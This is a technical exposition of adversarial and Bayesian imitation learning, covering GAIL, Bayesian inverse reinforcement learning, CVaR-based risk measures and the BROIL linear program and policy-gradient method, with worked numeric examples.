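Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, sets up a similar game with neural networks. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy using the discriminator's output as the reward, and the two steps alternate. The designer doesn't have to supply features or a model of the environment, but the learner must be able to practise in the environment.

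With two extra terms, the worst-case margin problem covers this method as well:

max over π, min over r, of [ ρ(π, r) − ρ(π_E, r) + ψ(r) + βH(π) ]

The function ψ(r) penalises the opponent for choosing some rewards, so that it cannot exploit every chance feature of a small set of demonstrations. H(π), the entropy of the learner's actions, favours policies that keep some randomness, and β sets its weight. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that GAIL's choice of ψ turns the opponent's problem into a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between the two policies' occupancies that is zero only when they are identical.

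The calculation is easier with a quadratic penalty, which Zhou and colleagues use. Let ψ(r) = (α/2) Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)², where d is the average of the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancies. If R allows any reward table, the opponent can minimise each entry separately, and the worst reward is

r(s, a) = (u_E(s, a) − u_π(s, a)) / (α d(s, a))

This reward is positive for actions that the demonstrator takes more often than the learner and negative for those that the learner takes more often. Its magnitude is at most 2/α. Substituting it back gives a lowest score of −(1/2α) Σ (u_E − u_π)²/d, ignoring the entropy term. The score is zero if the occupancies match and negative otherwise, so the learner again does best by copying the demonstrator. A larger α makes the rewards smaller but gives the learner no information about which departures from the demonstrator would be improvements.

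### What recent theory adds

Most recent theory asks how much data this game needs. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study the game without penalties. Their learner fits a model of the environment as it practises. They assume that each episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the sets the learner searches contain the true reward, the true dynamics and an optimal policy. To come within ε of the demonstrator, the learner needs a number of demonstrations of the order of

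σ_E² ln|R| / ε²

up to logarithmic factors, where σ_E² is the variance of the demonstrator's return and |R| measures the size of the reward set. Consistent demonstrators are therefore cheaper to imitate: if the standard deviation of the return falls from 0.5 to 0.1, this term falls by a factor of 25. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the factor σ_E²/ε², which leaves only ln|R| as possible room for improvement. The practice that their learner needs grows with 1/ε² too. Their lower limit on practice shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, however, which fits with the fact that cloning can succeed with no practice at all.

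*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses the entropy-regularised game for linear rewards and an agent that knows the environment. The error in its analysis shrinks like 1/n for n demonstrations, compared with 1/√n in earlier results, even if no reward in the set explains the demonstrator perfectly. But this error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's and the demonstrator's trajectories, relative to the best policy in the class. Even when that class contains the demonstrator, Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence of order 1/n into a gap in return of order 1/√n, so the faster rate does not automatically carry over to the margin.

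Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, in a deterministic environment, solving this game is equivalent to a restricted form of behavioural cloning. The policy is still fitted by maximum likelihood, but it must be optimal for some reward in R when the objective includes entropy.

Zhou and colleagues penalise both sides of the game and do not assume the agent knows the environment. With N demonstrations and K practice episodes, their error is of the order of 1/N + 1/K, even for a demonstrator who acts at random. This bound applies to the game with its penalties included and held fixed, not to the plain shortfall against the demonstrator, so it does not contradict the 1/ε² lower bounds for ordinary imitation.

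None of these three results implies that the learner will outperform the demonstrator. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* pursues that aim by adding a curiosity bonus to the game. The bonus rewards the learner for reaching transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly, which moves the solution away from an exact copy. In experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, the learner achieved higher returns than the demonstrator. In the theory, exceeding the demonstrator is only a conjecture, and the bonus weakens the guarantee. Because the learner could still copy the demonstrator, its worst-case shortfall is at most λ times the extra curiosity bonus it collects compared with the demonstrator, where λ is the weight on the bonus. This limit is usually above zero. Curiosity improves the return only if the unfamiliar transitions happen to be good, and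 the demonstrations contain no evidence that they are.

### When the worst reward contradicts the demonstrations

In all of these sets, the demonstrations fix the baseline but do not rule out any reward, so the opponent may choose a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour makes no sense. Even if a driver brakes for every pedestrian, a set with both signs contains a reward for hitting them. Brown and colleagues argue that planning against such an opponent leads to overly conservative behaviour, such as a robot never crossing an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. In the margin problem, the learner does not drive more safely than the demonstrator because the improvement would be a loss under some reward in R.

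The natural reply is to restrict R to rewards that fit the demonstrations. One test, close to that of Kim and colleagues, caps the demonstrator's optimal regret at some tolerance δ. For linear rewards this means

w · μ_π − w · μ_E ≤ δ for every policy π

Suppose the demonstrator has counts (2, 1), the learner's policy has counts (3, 1.5), and the only other option is to do nothing, with counts (0, 0). Under a reward with a weight of −1 on the first feature, the demonstrator scores 2 less than doing nothing, so the test rejects that reward when δ = 1. Among the remaining weights, the lowest margin of the learner's policy is −0.5 instead of −1. With δ = 0.2, it is −0.1.

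The restriction makes it less risky to depart from the demonstrator, but it does not raise v*. The test removes rewards that contradict the demonstrations, meaning those under which the demonstrator's optimal regret is large. Since v* is the smallest optimal regret in the set, it stays the same as long as δ is at least v*. In the example, v* is still zero because the set still contains the reward that is zero everywhere. Excluding that reward would not raise v* if another reward in the set also makes the demonstrator optimal. If δ is too small to allow for the demonstrator's actual mistakes, the test may exclude the true reward, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

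An agent that chooses the policy with the best worst case can therefore guarantee an improvement on the demonstrator only if it has information that the demonstrations don't contain, such as whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. Without such information, it has reason to depart from the demonstrator only if it treats some of the remaining rewards as less likely than others.

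## Weighing reward hypotheses by their probability

A worst-case agent treats every reward in its set alike, even those that fit the demonstrations badly. An agent with a posterior over rewards can accept a small loss under an unlikely reward in return for a gain under the likely ones.

### How demonstrations change the probabilities

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior from the prior P(r) and the demonstrations D:

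P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r) P(r)

The likelihood P(D | r) is the probability that a demonstrator pursuing r would have acted as recorded, so the agent needs a model of how demonstrators choose. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used what later papers call a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator:

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, all under reward r. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over the recorded steps. The inverse temperature β represents confidence in the demonstrator. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random and the posterior equals the prior, while a very large β implies that almost every recorded action is optimal.

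Suppose that the only real choice on the tiled floor is whether to set off on the direct route or the detour, and that the penalty for a red tile is 1, 2.5 or 10 with equal prior probability. The detour's return is 0.73 lower than the direct route's if the penalty is 1, 0.62 higher if it is 2.5, and 7.37 higher if it is 10.

| | Red costs 1 | Red costs 2.5 | Red costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a detour, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
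| Posterior after one detour, β = 1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Posterior after three detours, β = 1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Posterior after one detour, β = 5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Posterior after three detours, β = 5 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

With β = 1, a demonstrator who faced a penalty of 2.5 for crossing would still cross about a third of the time, so three detours in a row are evidence that the penalty is 10 rather than 2.5. With β = 5, the same demonstrator would nearly always go round, so repeated detours hardly help to distinguish the two penalties. The same recordings therefore support different posteriors depending on β, which the designer usually has to choose. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling β, so a value of β is meaningful only once the designer has fixed the scale of the rewards.

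Other models of the demonstrator fit the same framework. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention one in which the demonstrator acts rationally apart from rare lapses, and note that each model leads to a different likelihood.

The prior matters most where the demonstrations are uninformative. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a designer who knows nothing, and a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably carry little reward. If no recorded choice depended on the penalty for crossing some surface, the posterior for that penalty stays close to the prior, so the prior determines how dangerous the surface looks.

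### Sampling from the posterior

When the weights are continuous, the posterior rarely has a usable formula, so the agent samples rewards from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It starts from some weights w, makes a small random change to get w′, and divides the posterior at w′ by the posterior at w. The unknown constant in Bayes' theorem cancels in this ratio. If the ratio is at least 1, the agent moves to w′. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio and stays at w the rest of the time. Over many repetitions, the agent visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

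Brown and colleagues set β to 10 in their experiments for *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL). They discarded the first 500 steps, which still depend on the starting point, and kept every fifth step after that because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. A sample of 2,000 rewards, each with probability 1/2,000, therefore takes about 10,500 steps, and each step requires solving a planning problem to find Q* for a new reward.

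Ramachandran and Amir reduced this computation by reusing the optimal policy from one step of the walk to the next. It often stays optimal after a small change in the reward, and otherwise a few steps of policy iteration are usually enough to update it. They also proved that the walk converges quickly under a uniform prior, but only if the rewards shrink in inverse proportion to the number of states. For a fixed β, the likelihoods of any two rewards can then differ by no more than a constant factor. They argue that the rewards can be rescaled afterwards, but this does not restore the posterior that larger rewards would have produced. The theorem therefore offers little assurance of quick convergence when the demonstrations are very informative.

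Bajgar and colleagues reverse the calculation. Their sampler proposes the Q-values and recovers the reward from them:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

This requires averaging over next states instead of solving a planning problem. A smooth approximation to the maximum also lets the sampler follow the gradient of the posterior, so it can take longer steps that it is still likely to accept. In the paper's tests, it scaled better than Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, and it works in continuous state spaces.

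### A faster route through preferences

Someone who can rank the demonstrations gives the agent a much cheaper likelihood. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, introduced Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which models each comparison between two recordings i and j as

P(j preferred to i | w) = exp(β w·Φⱼ) / ( exp(β w·Φᵢ) + exp(β w·Φⱼ) )

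where Φᵢ is the total of the features along recording i. As with the demonstrator's feature counts, the agent calculates these totals only once, and testing a new w needs no planning and no access to the environment. On Atari games, a laptop drew 100,000 rewards in about five minutes, whereas ordinary Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor to draw one.

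Bayesian REX learns its features by training a neural network on the demonstrations, partly on tasks such as predicting the next state. It then freezes the network and samples only the weights of the last layer. The posterior therefore covers uncertainty about how much the learned features matter, but not about whether they are the right ones.

The two methods also need different data. On small grids, ordinary Bayesian IRL did significantly better when both methods received more than five optimal demonstrations without rankings. Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were ranked but suboptimal.

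### Value at risk and its defects

Each policy now has a distribution of scores, one for each sampled reward, and the agent has to reduce that distribution to a single number. The mean can be badly misleading. When Brown, Coleman and colleagues scored policies for the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a mean predicted return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained policies. It earned no points, but it survived until the emulator timed out, and many sampled rewards gave a small positive reward for every step. But the fifth percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best trained policy.

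Such a percentile is known as the value at risk (VaR). For a score X and a confidence level α,

VaR_α[X] = sup { x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ α }

The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the highest score that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. It does not depend on how bad the remaining cases are. In the four-policy example, the shortcut has a margin of +10 with probability 0.9, so its VaR at α = 0.9 is +10, and would still be +10 if the other margin were −3,000 instead of −3.

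VaR is also hard to optimise. Suppose policy A has a margin of −9 under one reward of probability 0.1 and +1 under all others, and policy B has the same margins except that its −9 falls under a different reward of probability 0.1. Both have a VaR of +1 at α = 0.9. An agent that tosses a coin in each episode to choose between them has a margin of −4 under both of the bad rewards, so its VaR is −4. A search that improves the policy in small steps can therefore get stuck at A or B, because the policies between them score worse. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, describe this problem of multiple local optima for financial portfolios. Brown and colleagues note that optimising VaR for a policy with uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

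### Averaging the tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst 1 − α share of the probability. At α = 0.9, A and B each have a CVaR of −9 and the coin toss has a CVaR of −4, so mixing the policies helps. In general, a mixture's CVaR is at least the corresponding average of the separate CVaRs, so a local optimum is also a global one.

With a finite sample, the worst share may end partway through a hypothesis. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that CVaR is then not simply the average of the outcomes beyond VaR, and that the calculation has to split the hypothesis. At α = 0.8, the worst fifth of the shortcut's distribution contains all of r2, with probability 0.1, and another 0.1 from r1:

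(0.1 × (−3) + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = 3.5

Averaging every margin at or below VaR would give 8.7, and averaging only those strictly below it would give −3. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, written here for scores where higher is better, does the splitting automatically:

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) )

where (y)₊ is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. For a finite sample, Javed and colleagues observe that it is enough to try each sampled score as σ. For the shortcut at α = 0.8, σ = −3 gives −3 and σ = 10 gives 10 − (0.1 × 13)/0.2 = 3.5, which is the maximum.

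Sarykalin and colleagues point out that CVaR can perform worse than VaR on new data when the tail of the distribution is modelled badly, because VaR ignores the tail, where estimates are often poorest. Here the tail consists of rewards to which the prior and β give little probability, so it depends heavily on modelling choices. CVaR also needs a large enough sample, since 2,000 sampled rewards leave 100 in the tail at α = 0.95 but only 20 at α = 0.99.

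### The BROIL objective

Brown and colleagues combine the mean with CVaR and let the user set the balance:

max over π of λ · E[margin] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[margin]

Another version uses the return in place of the margin. In both versions, E and CVaR are taken over the posterior, so the risk comes from not knowing the reward, not from chance in the environment. If a policy crashes in one episode out of a thousand, its expected return under each reward already includes the crash, and CVaR adds no further penalty for that episode.

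At λ = 1, the objective is the mean margin, and the agent can plan for the average reward, as Ramachandran and Amir proved. At λ = 0, the objective depends only on the tail. When α = 0, the tail is the whole distribution, so the objective is the mean margin for any λ. The tail shrinks as α approaches 1, and with 2,000 equally weighted samples it contains only the worst one from α = 0.9995 upwards. At λ = 0, the objective is then the worst-case margin over the sampled rewards. Unlike the worst case over a fixed set, this minimum tends to fall as the agent draws more samples, because a larger sample is likely to include more extreme rewards.

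The four policies score as follows:

| Policy | Mean margin | CVaR at α = 0.9 | CVaR at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 8.7 | −3 | 3.5 |
| Cautious | −5.3 | −6 | −6 |
| Refined | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

At α = 0.9, an agent that has to pick one of the four scores the shortcut at 8.7λ − 3(1 − λ) and the refined policy at 0.95λ + 0.5(1 − λ). The scores are equal when 11.25λ = 3.5, or λ ≈ 0.31. The agent picks the refined policy below that value and the shortcut above it. At α = 0.8, the shortcut has both the higher mean and the higher CVaR, so the agent picks it at every λ.

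Even an agent that considers only the tail switches to the shortcut once α falls below about 0.86. The reward hypotheses are unchanged, and the shortcut still loses 3 under r2, but at α = 0.8 the tail average gives equal weight to that loss and the gain under r1. Setting λ is therefore not enough, and a designer choosing α should also ask how improbable a reward has to be before a loss under it becomes acceptable.

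### What the objective guarantees

Suppose the baseline is attainable and λ = 0. Copying the demonstrator then has a CVaR of zero, so the best CVaR is at least zero. Now suppose the chosen policy were worse than the demonstrator with a probability above 1 − α. The worst 1 − α share would then consist entirely of negative margins, and its average would be negative. That contradicts a CVaR of at least zero, so

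P(margin ≥ 0 | D) ≥ α

Under the posterior, the policy matches or beats the demonstrator with probability at least α. A CVaR of at least zero also limits the size of the losses, which the probability guarantee alone does not. For example, at α = 0.9, the shortcut matches or beats the demonstrator with probability exactly 0.9, but its CVaR is −3.

At λ above 0, the probability guarantee can fail. With α = 0.95, the CVaRs of the shortcut and the refined policy are the same as at α = 0.9, so an agent with λ = 0.5 picks the shortcut, which does at least as well as the demonstrator with probability 0.9 and not 0.95. Some protection remains. Copying still scores zero, so the chosen policy's score is at least zero, and for λ below 1 this gives

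CVaR_α[margin] ≥ −(λ / (1 − λ)) · E[margin]

At λ = 0.25, for example, the average loss in the tail can be at most a third of the mean gain. The mean margin is not negative at any λ, because CVaR cannot exceed the mean.

A designer who wants the full guarantee and a high mean can instead maximise the mean subject to a CVaR of at least zero. At α = 0.9, an agent that may mix policies can take the shortcut in one episode out of seven and follow the refined policy in the rest. The margin under r2 is then zero, and the mean margin is about 2.06, more than twice that of the refined policy alone.

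The agent assigns these probabilities itself, so they are only as accurate as its model of the demonstrator. When the feature counts are estimates, the proof applies only to the estimated margin.

### Why agreement removes uncertainty

With a linear reward, the margin depends only on the differences between the learner's and the demonstrator's feature counts. Writing Δ for μ_π − μ_E,

margin = w · Δ = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_kΔ_k

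If the learner's count for feature j equals the demonstrator's, Δⱼ is zero and the weight wⱼ drops out of the regret. The learner may not know whether the feature is good or bad, but it gains or loses the same amount from it as the demonstrator does. Matching the demonstrator's count does not generally remove wⱼ from the return, because there wⱼ multiplies the learner's whole count.

If the posterior over the weights is roughly normal, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the trade-off has a simple form. The margin then has mean m · Δ and standard deviation s = √(ΔᵀΣΔ), and the formula for a normal distribution that Sarykalin and colleagues give, with its sign changed for gains, turns the BROIL objective into

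m · Δ − (1 − λ) k s

where k is about 1.75 at α = 0.9 and 2.06 at α = 0.95. At λ = 0 and α = 0.95, it is worth departing from the demonstrator on a single feature only if the mean of its weight is more than 2.06 standard deviations from zero.

Suppose one feature has a weight of 1 ± 0.1 (mean and standard deviation) and another, independent of it, has a weight of 0.5 ± 1. A policy with 2 more units of the first feature than the demonstrator, and the same amount of the second, has a mean margin of 2 and a CVaR of 1.59 at α = 0.95. Adding 1 unit of the second feature raises the mean to 2.5 but lowers the CVaR to 0.40, so the agent should add it only if λ is above about 0.70. At lower values of λ, the agent beats the demonstrator on the first feature, whose weight is less uncertain, while copying the demonstrator on the second.

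The worst-case approach required the designer to supply this kind of knowledge, but an agent with a posterior over rewards can infer some of it from the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator goes round the red tile in nine recordings and crosses it in one. With β = 1, the best-fitting penalty for the red tile is about 4.25. A penalty of 1.81 or less would make crossing the better choice, but it makes these recordings at least 40 times less likely than 4.25 does. The agent can conclude that the crossing was probably a mistake and go round every time, which beats the demonstrator's average by 0.22 if the penalty is 4.25. A behavioural clone would cross in one episode out of ten.

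The same calculation penalises good policies that are unlike the demonstrations. In the game Breakout, Brown, Coleman and colleagues trained a policy on the most probable reward. It scored 401 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. But the fifth percentile of its predicted return was −370, well below that of a policy that never released the ball. They suggest that this happened because no demonstration reached the upper bricks, so it remained possible that only the lower ones were worth hitting. They then added one run of each policy to the ranking, placing the successful one above all the demonstrations and the idle one below them. The fifth percentile became 289 for the successful policy and −13.5 for the idle one.

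## Computing the policy

If the agent knows the transition probabilities and can list all the states, solving a single linear program gives an exactly optimal policy for the BROIL objective. If the states are continuous or the dynamics are unknown, the agent has to improve a policy gradually through trial and error.

The same example illustrates both methods. A delivery robot can save time by driving across a lawn. It receives a reward of 1 for each parcel delivered, but it is uncertain how much the demonstrator minds tyre marks on the grass, and four reward hypotheses remain. Every episode begins with a noisy motor start-up, which reduces the reward by 8 under hypothesis A and has no effect on it under the others. The demonstrator delivers 5 parcels per episode with 2 steps on the grass. The robot's current policy delivers 7 parcels per episode with 6 steps on the grass.

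| Hypothesis | Probability | Value of a step on grass | Robot's return | Demonstrator's return | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.2 | −2.6 | +2.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | +0.8 |
| D | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

### The linear program

The program of Brown and colleagues has three kinds of variables: an occupancy u(s, a) for each state and action, as in LPAL, a threshold σ, and a slack variable zᵢ for each sampled reward. With pᵢ for the probability of hypothesis i, rᵢ for its reward table and wᵢ for its feature weights, the program is

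maximise λ Σᵢ pᵢ (rᵢ · u − wᵢ · μ̂_E) + (1 − λ) [ σ − Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α) ]

subject to

- zᵢ ≥ σ − (rᵢ · u − wᵢ · μ̂_E) and zᵢ ≥ 0, for every hypothesis i
- Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a} P(s | s′, a) u(s′, a), for every state s
- u(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action

The second line contains the same flow constraints as LPAL, with p₀(s) for the probability of starting in s.

The slack variables zᵢ replace the term (σ − margin)₊ in the CVaR formula, which is not linear because it has a kink at zero. A larger zᵢ lowers the objective, so the solver makes each one as small as the constraints allow, which is (σ − margin)₊. For the robot's current policy at α = 0.8, the best threshold is σ = 0.8. Hypothesis D then has a slack of 2.8 and the others have none, so the CVaR is 0.8 − (0.1 × 2.8)/0.2 = −0.6.

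The program's standard form in the paper's appendix mistakenly has a plus sign before the slacks, which would let the slacks and the objective grow without limit. The equation in the main text has the correct minus sign.

The demonstrator's feature counts μ̂_E appear in both the averaged term and the slack constraints, but they affect the solution only through the constraints. They subtract λ Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ · μ̂_E from the averaged term, which is 2.4λ in the example whatever the robot does, so Brown and colleagues drop it. In the slack constraints, they subtract a different number for each hypothesis (−2.6, 5, 4.4 and 3) and so change which hypotheses fall below the threshold.

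*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) covers a case where the baseline does cancel. In that paper, CVaR measures the risk from random outcomes under a single reward. A fixed reference trajectory has only one return under that reward, so subtracting it shifts every policy's CVaR by the same amount.

Dividing the solver's occupancies by their state totals gives the policy, as in LPAL. The policy may well be random. In a factory maintenance problem with four stages of wear, the solution at λ = 0 replaced parts only some of the time in two of the stages, as a hedge between costly repairs and costly breakdowns. The division is undefined for states with zero occupancy, so the program doesn't specify an action there. This is harmless while the model is right, because the policy never reaches those states, but a designer should add a fallback action in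 case a disturbance puts the system in one.

### How large a problem it can handle

With S states, A actions and N sampled rewards, the program has S × A + N + 1 variables. Brown and colleagues report that a standard solver on a laptop took 119.34 seconds on average for a 60-by-60 grid, which has 3,600 states. *Supplementary Materials for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) also plots the running time for the maintenance problem. The time stayed within a few hundred seconds as the number of states grew into the thousands with 200 rewards, and as the number of rewards grew into the thousands with 100 states.

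These times exclude sampling the rewards. With ordinary Bayesian IRL, sampling may well take longer than solving the linear program.

Brown and colleagues compare their method's two minutes with the two hours an earlier CVaR method took on a grid of similar size. But the earlier method solves a harder problem, because its risk comes from chance events within an episode. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the best policy for that kind of risk generally depends on the history of the episode. For example, a robot that has already lost a lot may need to act differently from one that has not. In BROIL, the expected return under each hypothesis is linear in the occupancies, so a policy that depends only on the current state is enough.

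### Learning by practice

Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to continuous states and unknown dynamics with a policy-gradient method, PG-BROIL. The policy is usually a neural network, and each update changes its parameters slightly in the direction that appears to raise the objective. With the demonstrator as the baseline, one round works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories.
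2. Score every trajectory under every reward hypothesis, and average the scores for each hypothesis.
3. Subtract the demonstrator's estimated return, wᵢ · μ̂_E, to get a margin mᵢ for each hypothesis.
4. Try each mᵢ as the threshold in the CVaR formula and keep the best one, σ*.
5. Give hypothesis i the weight cᵢ = pᵢ (λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)) if mᵢ ≤ σ*, and cᵢ = λpᵢ otherwise.
6. Update the policy using the gradient estimate below.

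gradient ≈ average over trajectories of Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Σᵢ cᵢ Aᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better, under hypothesis i, the action is than the policy's average behaviour. Considering more hypotheses takes more computation but no more practice, because the agent scores the same trajectories under each one.

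Suppose the delivery robot records two trajectories, one with 8 parcels and 9 steps on the grass and the other with 6 parcels and 3 steps. Their average is 7 parcels and 6 steps, which gives the margins in the table. At α = 0.8, the four thresholds −2, 0.8, 2 and 2.8 give values of −2, −0.6, −1.2 and −3.2. The best threshold is σ* = 0.8, so C and D get the extra weight. At λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.15 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.3 for D.

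The update is then an ordinary policy gradient for the weighted sum of the four rewards, in which a parcel is worth 1.25 and a step on the grass −0.45. Without the motor cost, which is the same for both trajectories, the first scores 5.95 and the second 6.15. The update makes the second trajectory's choices more likely, so the robot starts to avoid the lawn. Under the posterior mean reward, a parcel is worth 1 and a step on the grass only −0.10. The first trajectory would then score 7.1 and the second 5.7, so the robot would use the lawn more.

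The demonstrator's return has zero gradient because the robot cannot change it, but it determines which hypotheses get the extra weight. Without the subtraction, A would have the lowest score, 0.2, and its probability of 0.3 would fill the whole tail. A's weight would rise to 0.9, and a step on the grass would be worth +0.10 in the weighted sum. The update would then send the robot onto the lawn only because of a motor cost that neither the robot nor the demonstrator can avoid.

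Javed and colleagues derive the baseline version in an appendix, but the main paper and its experiments use the return alone. Their results therefore show that the gradient method can work but do not test the baseline version. Unlike the linear program, the gradient method is not guaranteed to find the best policy, because a neural network's parameters can settle at a local optimum.

### Choosing the settings

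For tasks with demonstrations, Javed and colleagues ran the sampler for 20,000 steps but kept only 20 rewards, compared with 2,000 in BROIL. With 20 equally likely rewards, the tail contains only one reward at α = 0.95 and two at α = 0.9. There is little reason to keep so few when rewards are linear, because each additional reward requires only a dot product per trajectory. A reward that needs its own neural network takes more computation to evaluate.

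Javed and colleagues found that λ had little or no effect on behaviour when α was 0.8 or lower, and they used α values between 0.9 and 0.96. At lower α, the tail contains more of the distribution, so its average is closer to the mean. However, the α at which λ starts to matter depends on the posterior. In the delivery example, changing λ from 1 to 0.5 reversed the update even at α = 0.8.

No single λ suited every task. The reported results use 0.8 for a robot that collects rubbish, 0.15 for a robot arm and 0.3 for the Atari game Boxing. Javed and colleagues say they report the best λ they tried for the rubbish-collecting robot and Boxing. An agent without access to the true reward could not select λ by true performance. A designer can instead train policies at several values, compare their mean margin and CVaR under the posterior, and decide how much of one to give up for the other.

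Practice can also take many steps. The rubbish-collecting robot trained for 200,000 steps (50 rounds of 4,000), and the arm trained for 800 rounds. For both, Javed and colleagues used the weighted advantages in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

### A smooth alternative to CVaR

CVaR gives a hypothesis its extra weight suddenly, when its margin falls to the threshold. The entropic risk measure has no threshold:

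ERM_κ[m] = −(1/κ) log E[exp(−κm)]

where κ > 0 sets the aversion to risk. Its gradient multiplies each hypothesis's probability by exp(−κmᵢ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the delivery robot at κ = 1, hypothesis D gets 82% of the weight although its probability is only 10%. At κ = 0.1 it gets 14%. As κ approaches zero the measure becomes the mean, and as κ grows it approaches the worst case.

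The disadvantage of entropic risk is that a suitable value of κ depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on these weights as doubling κ, but leaves the hypotheses in CVaR's tail unchanged. Javed and colleagues used κ = 0.001 for balancing a pole on a cart and κ = 1 for collecting rubbish. Replacing CVaR with entropic risk in the linear program makes the problem nonlinear, but Brown and colleagues note that it remains convex and tractable.

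The guarantee against the demonstrator also changes. If the learner can copy the demonstrator and λ = 0, the best entropic score is at least zero, so E[exp(−κm)] is at most 1. Markov's inequality then gives

P(m ≤ −t | D) ≤ exp(−κt)

At κ = 1, the posterior probability of falling 3 or more behind the demonstrator is at most 5%. For a shortfall of t = 0 the bound is 1, so entropic risk limits large losses but, unlike CVaR, does not limit how often the learner does slightly worse.

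### Instability near λ = 0

In a navigation task, Javed and colleagues trained a robot to reach a goal past a region of unknown cost. The policy they trained at λ = 0 had a lower mean return and a lower CVaR than the one at λ = 0.2. At λ = 0 the objective is CVaR alone, so the optimal policy would have had a CVaR at least as high as the λ = 0.2 policy's, and the training must have failed to find it.

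Javed and colleagues blame an excessive focus on the tail, and suggest that the likely cause is the indicator function in the gradient (the on–off switch in step 5). They got similar results with entropic risk, which has no such switch, and this is evidence that the switch isn't the whole explanation.

The switch can cause trouble, though, because the weight formula counts a hypothesis at the threshold in full, even when only part of it fits in the tail. This is why the weights in the delivery example add up to 1.25 instead of 1. The navigation task had five hypotheses, the worst had a probability of 5%, and α was 0.96. While the robot crosses the region, only the worst hypothesis is in the tail, and the weights at λ = 0 add up to 0.05/0.04 = 1.25. If the robot avoids the region for a whole batch, all five returns are equal, so every hypothesis is at the threshold and the weights add up to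 1/0.04 = 25. Unless the software rescales the advantages, the gradient can become twenty times larger from one batch to the next.

Counting the threshold hypothesis only for the share that fits in the tail keeps the sum of the weights at 1. In the delivery example, this lowers C's weight from 0.6 to 0.35, and the robot still learns to avoid the lawn. The correction does not help when the tail consists of one or two hypotheses, because a small change in the policy can replace one with another that rewards the opposite behaviour. Sampling more reward functions, or setting λ somewhat above zero, makes these reversals less abrupt.

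### Larger problems

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the computation needed to obtain the posterior by replacing sampling with a neural network that estimates the mean, spread and correlations of the Q-values. The distribution over rewards then follows from the Q-values, as in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method, QVIRL, learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels.

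Bajgar and colleagues report policies optimised for CVaR only on small grids, where the benefit was slight. The policies maximised the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior, without subtracting a demonstrator's return. Returns were scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy for the true reward, and the policies were scored on rewards from an accurate but slow sampler. Compared with planning for the mean reward, optimising QVIRL's own CVaR raised the tail average from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered the mean from 106.4 to 89.6. With the slow sampler's posterior, the tail average rose from 59.9 to 62.1 and the mean fell only from 112.1 to 107.7. They conclude that QVIRL probably approximates the tail less well than the mean. A fast posterior is therefore of limited use to a cautious agent unless it is accurate about unlikely rewards.

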